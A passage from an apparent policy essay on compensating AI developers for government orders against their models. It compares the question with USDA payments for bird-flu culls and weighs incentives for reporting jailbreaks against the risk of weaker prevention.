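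Congress could pay compensation anyway, as it does for farmers. When the Department of Agriculture destroys a flock to stop bird flu, it compensates the owner for the birds, which gives farmers a reason to report outbreaks early. A developer that expected compensation might likewise report a jailbreak in its own model sooner, but it might also spend less on preventing one. The department ran into that problem with poultry, and since the end of 2024 it has required commercial farms that have had an outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before they can claim again.

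Compensation could also make officials too cautious if they had to find hundreds of millions of dollars before acting on a real threat. Congress could reduce that pressure by paying only when a later review finds an order unjustified, and by using a central fund instead of the department's own budget. It could also exclude the developer's lost profits and cover what customers spent on moving to another model, since the customers had no part in the dispute and no control over the safeguards.
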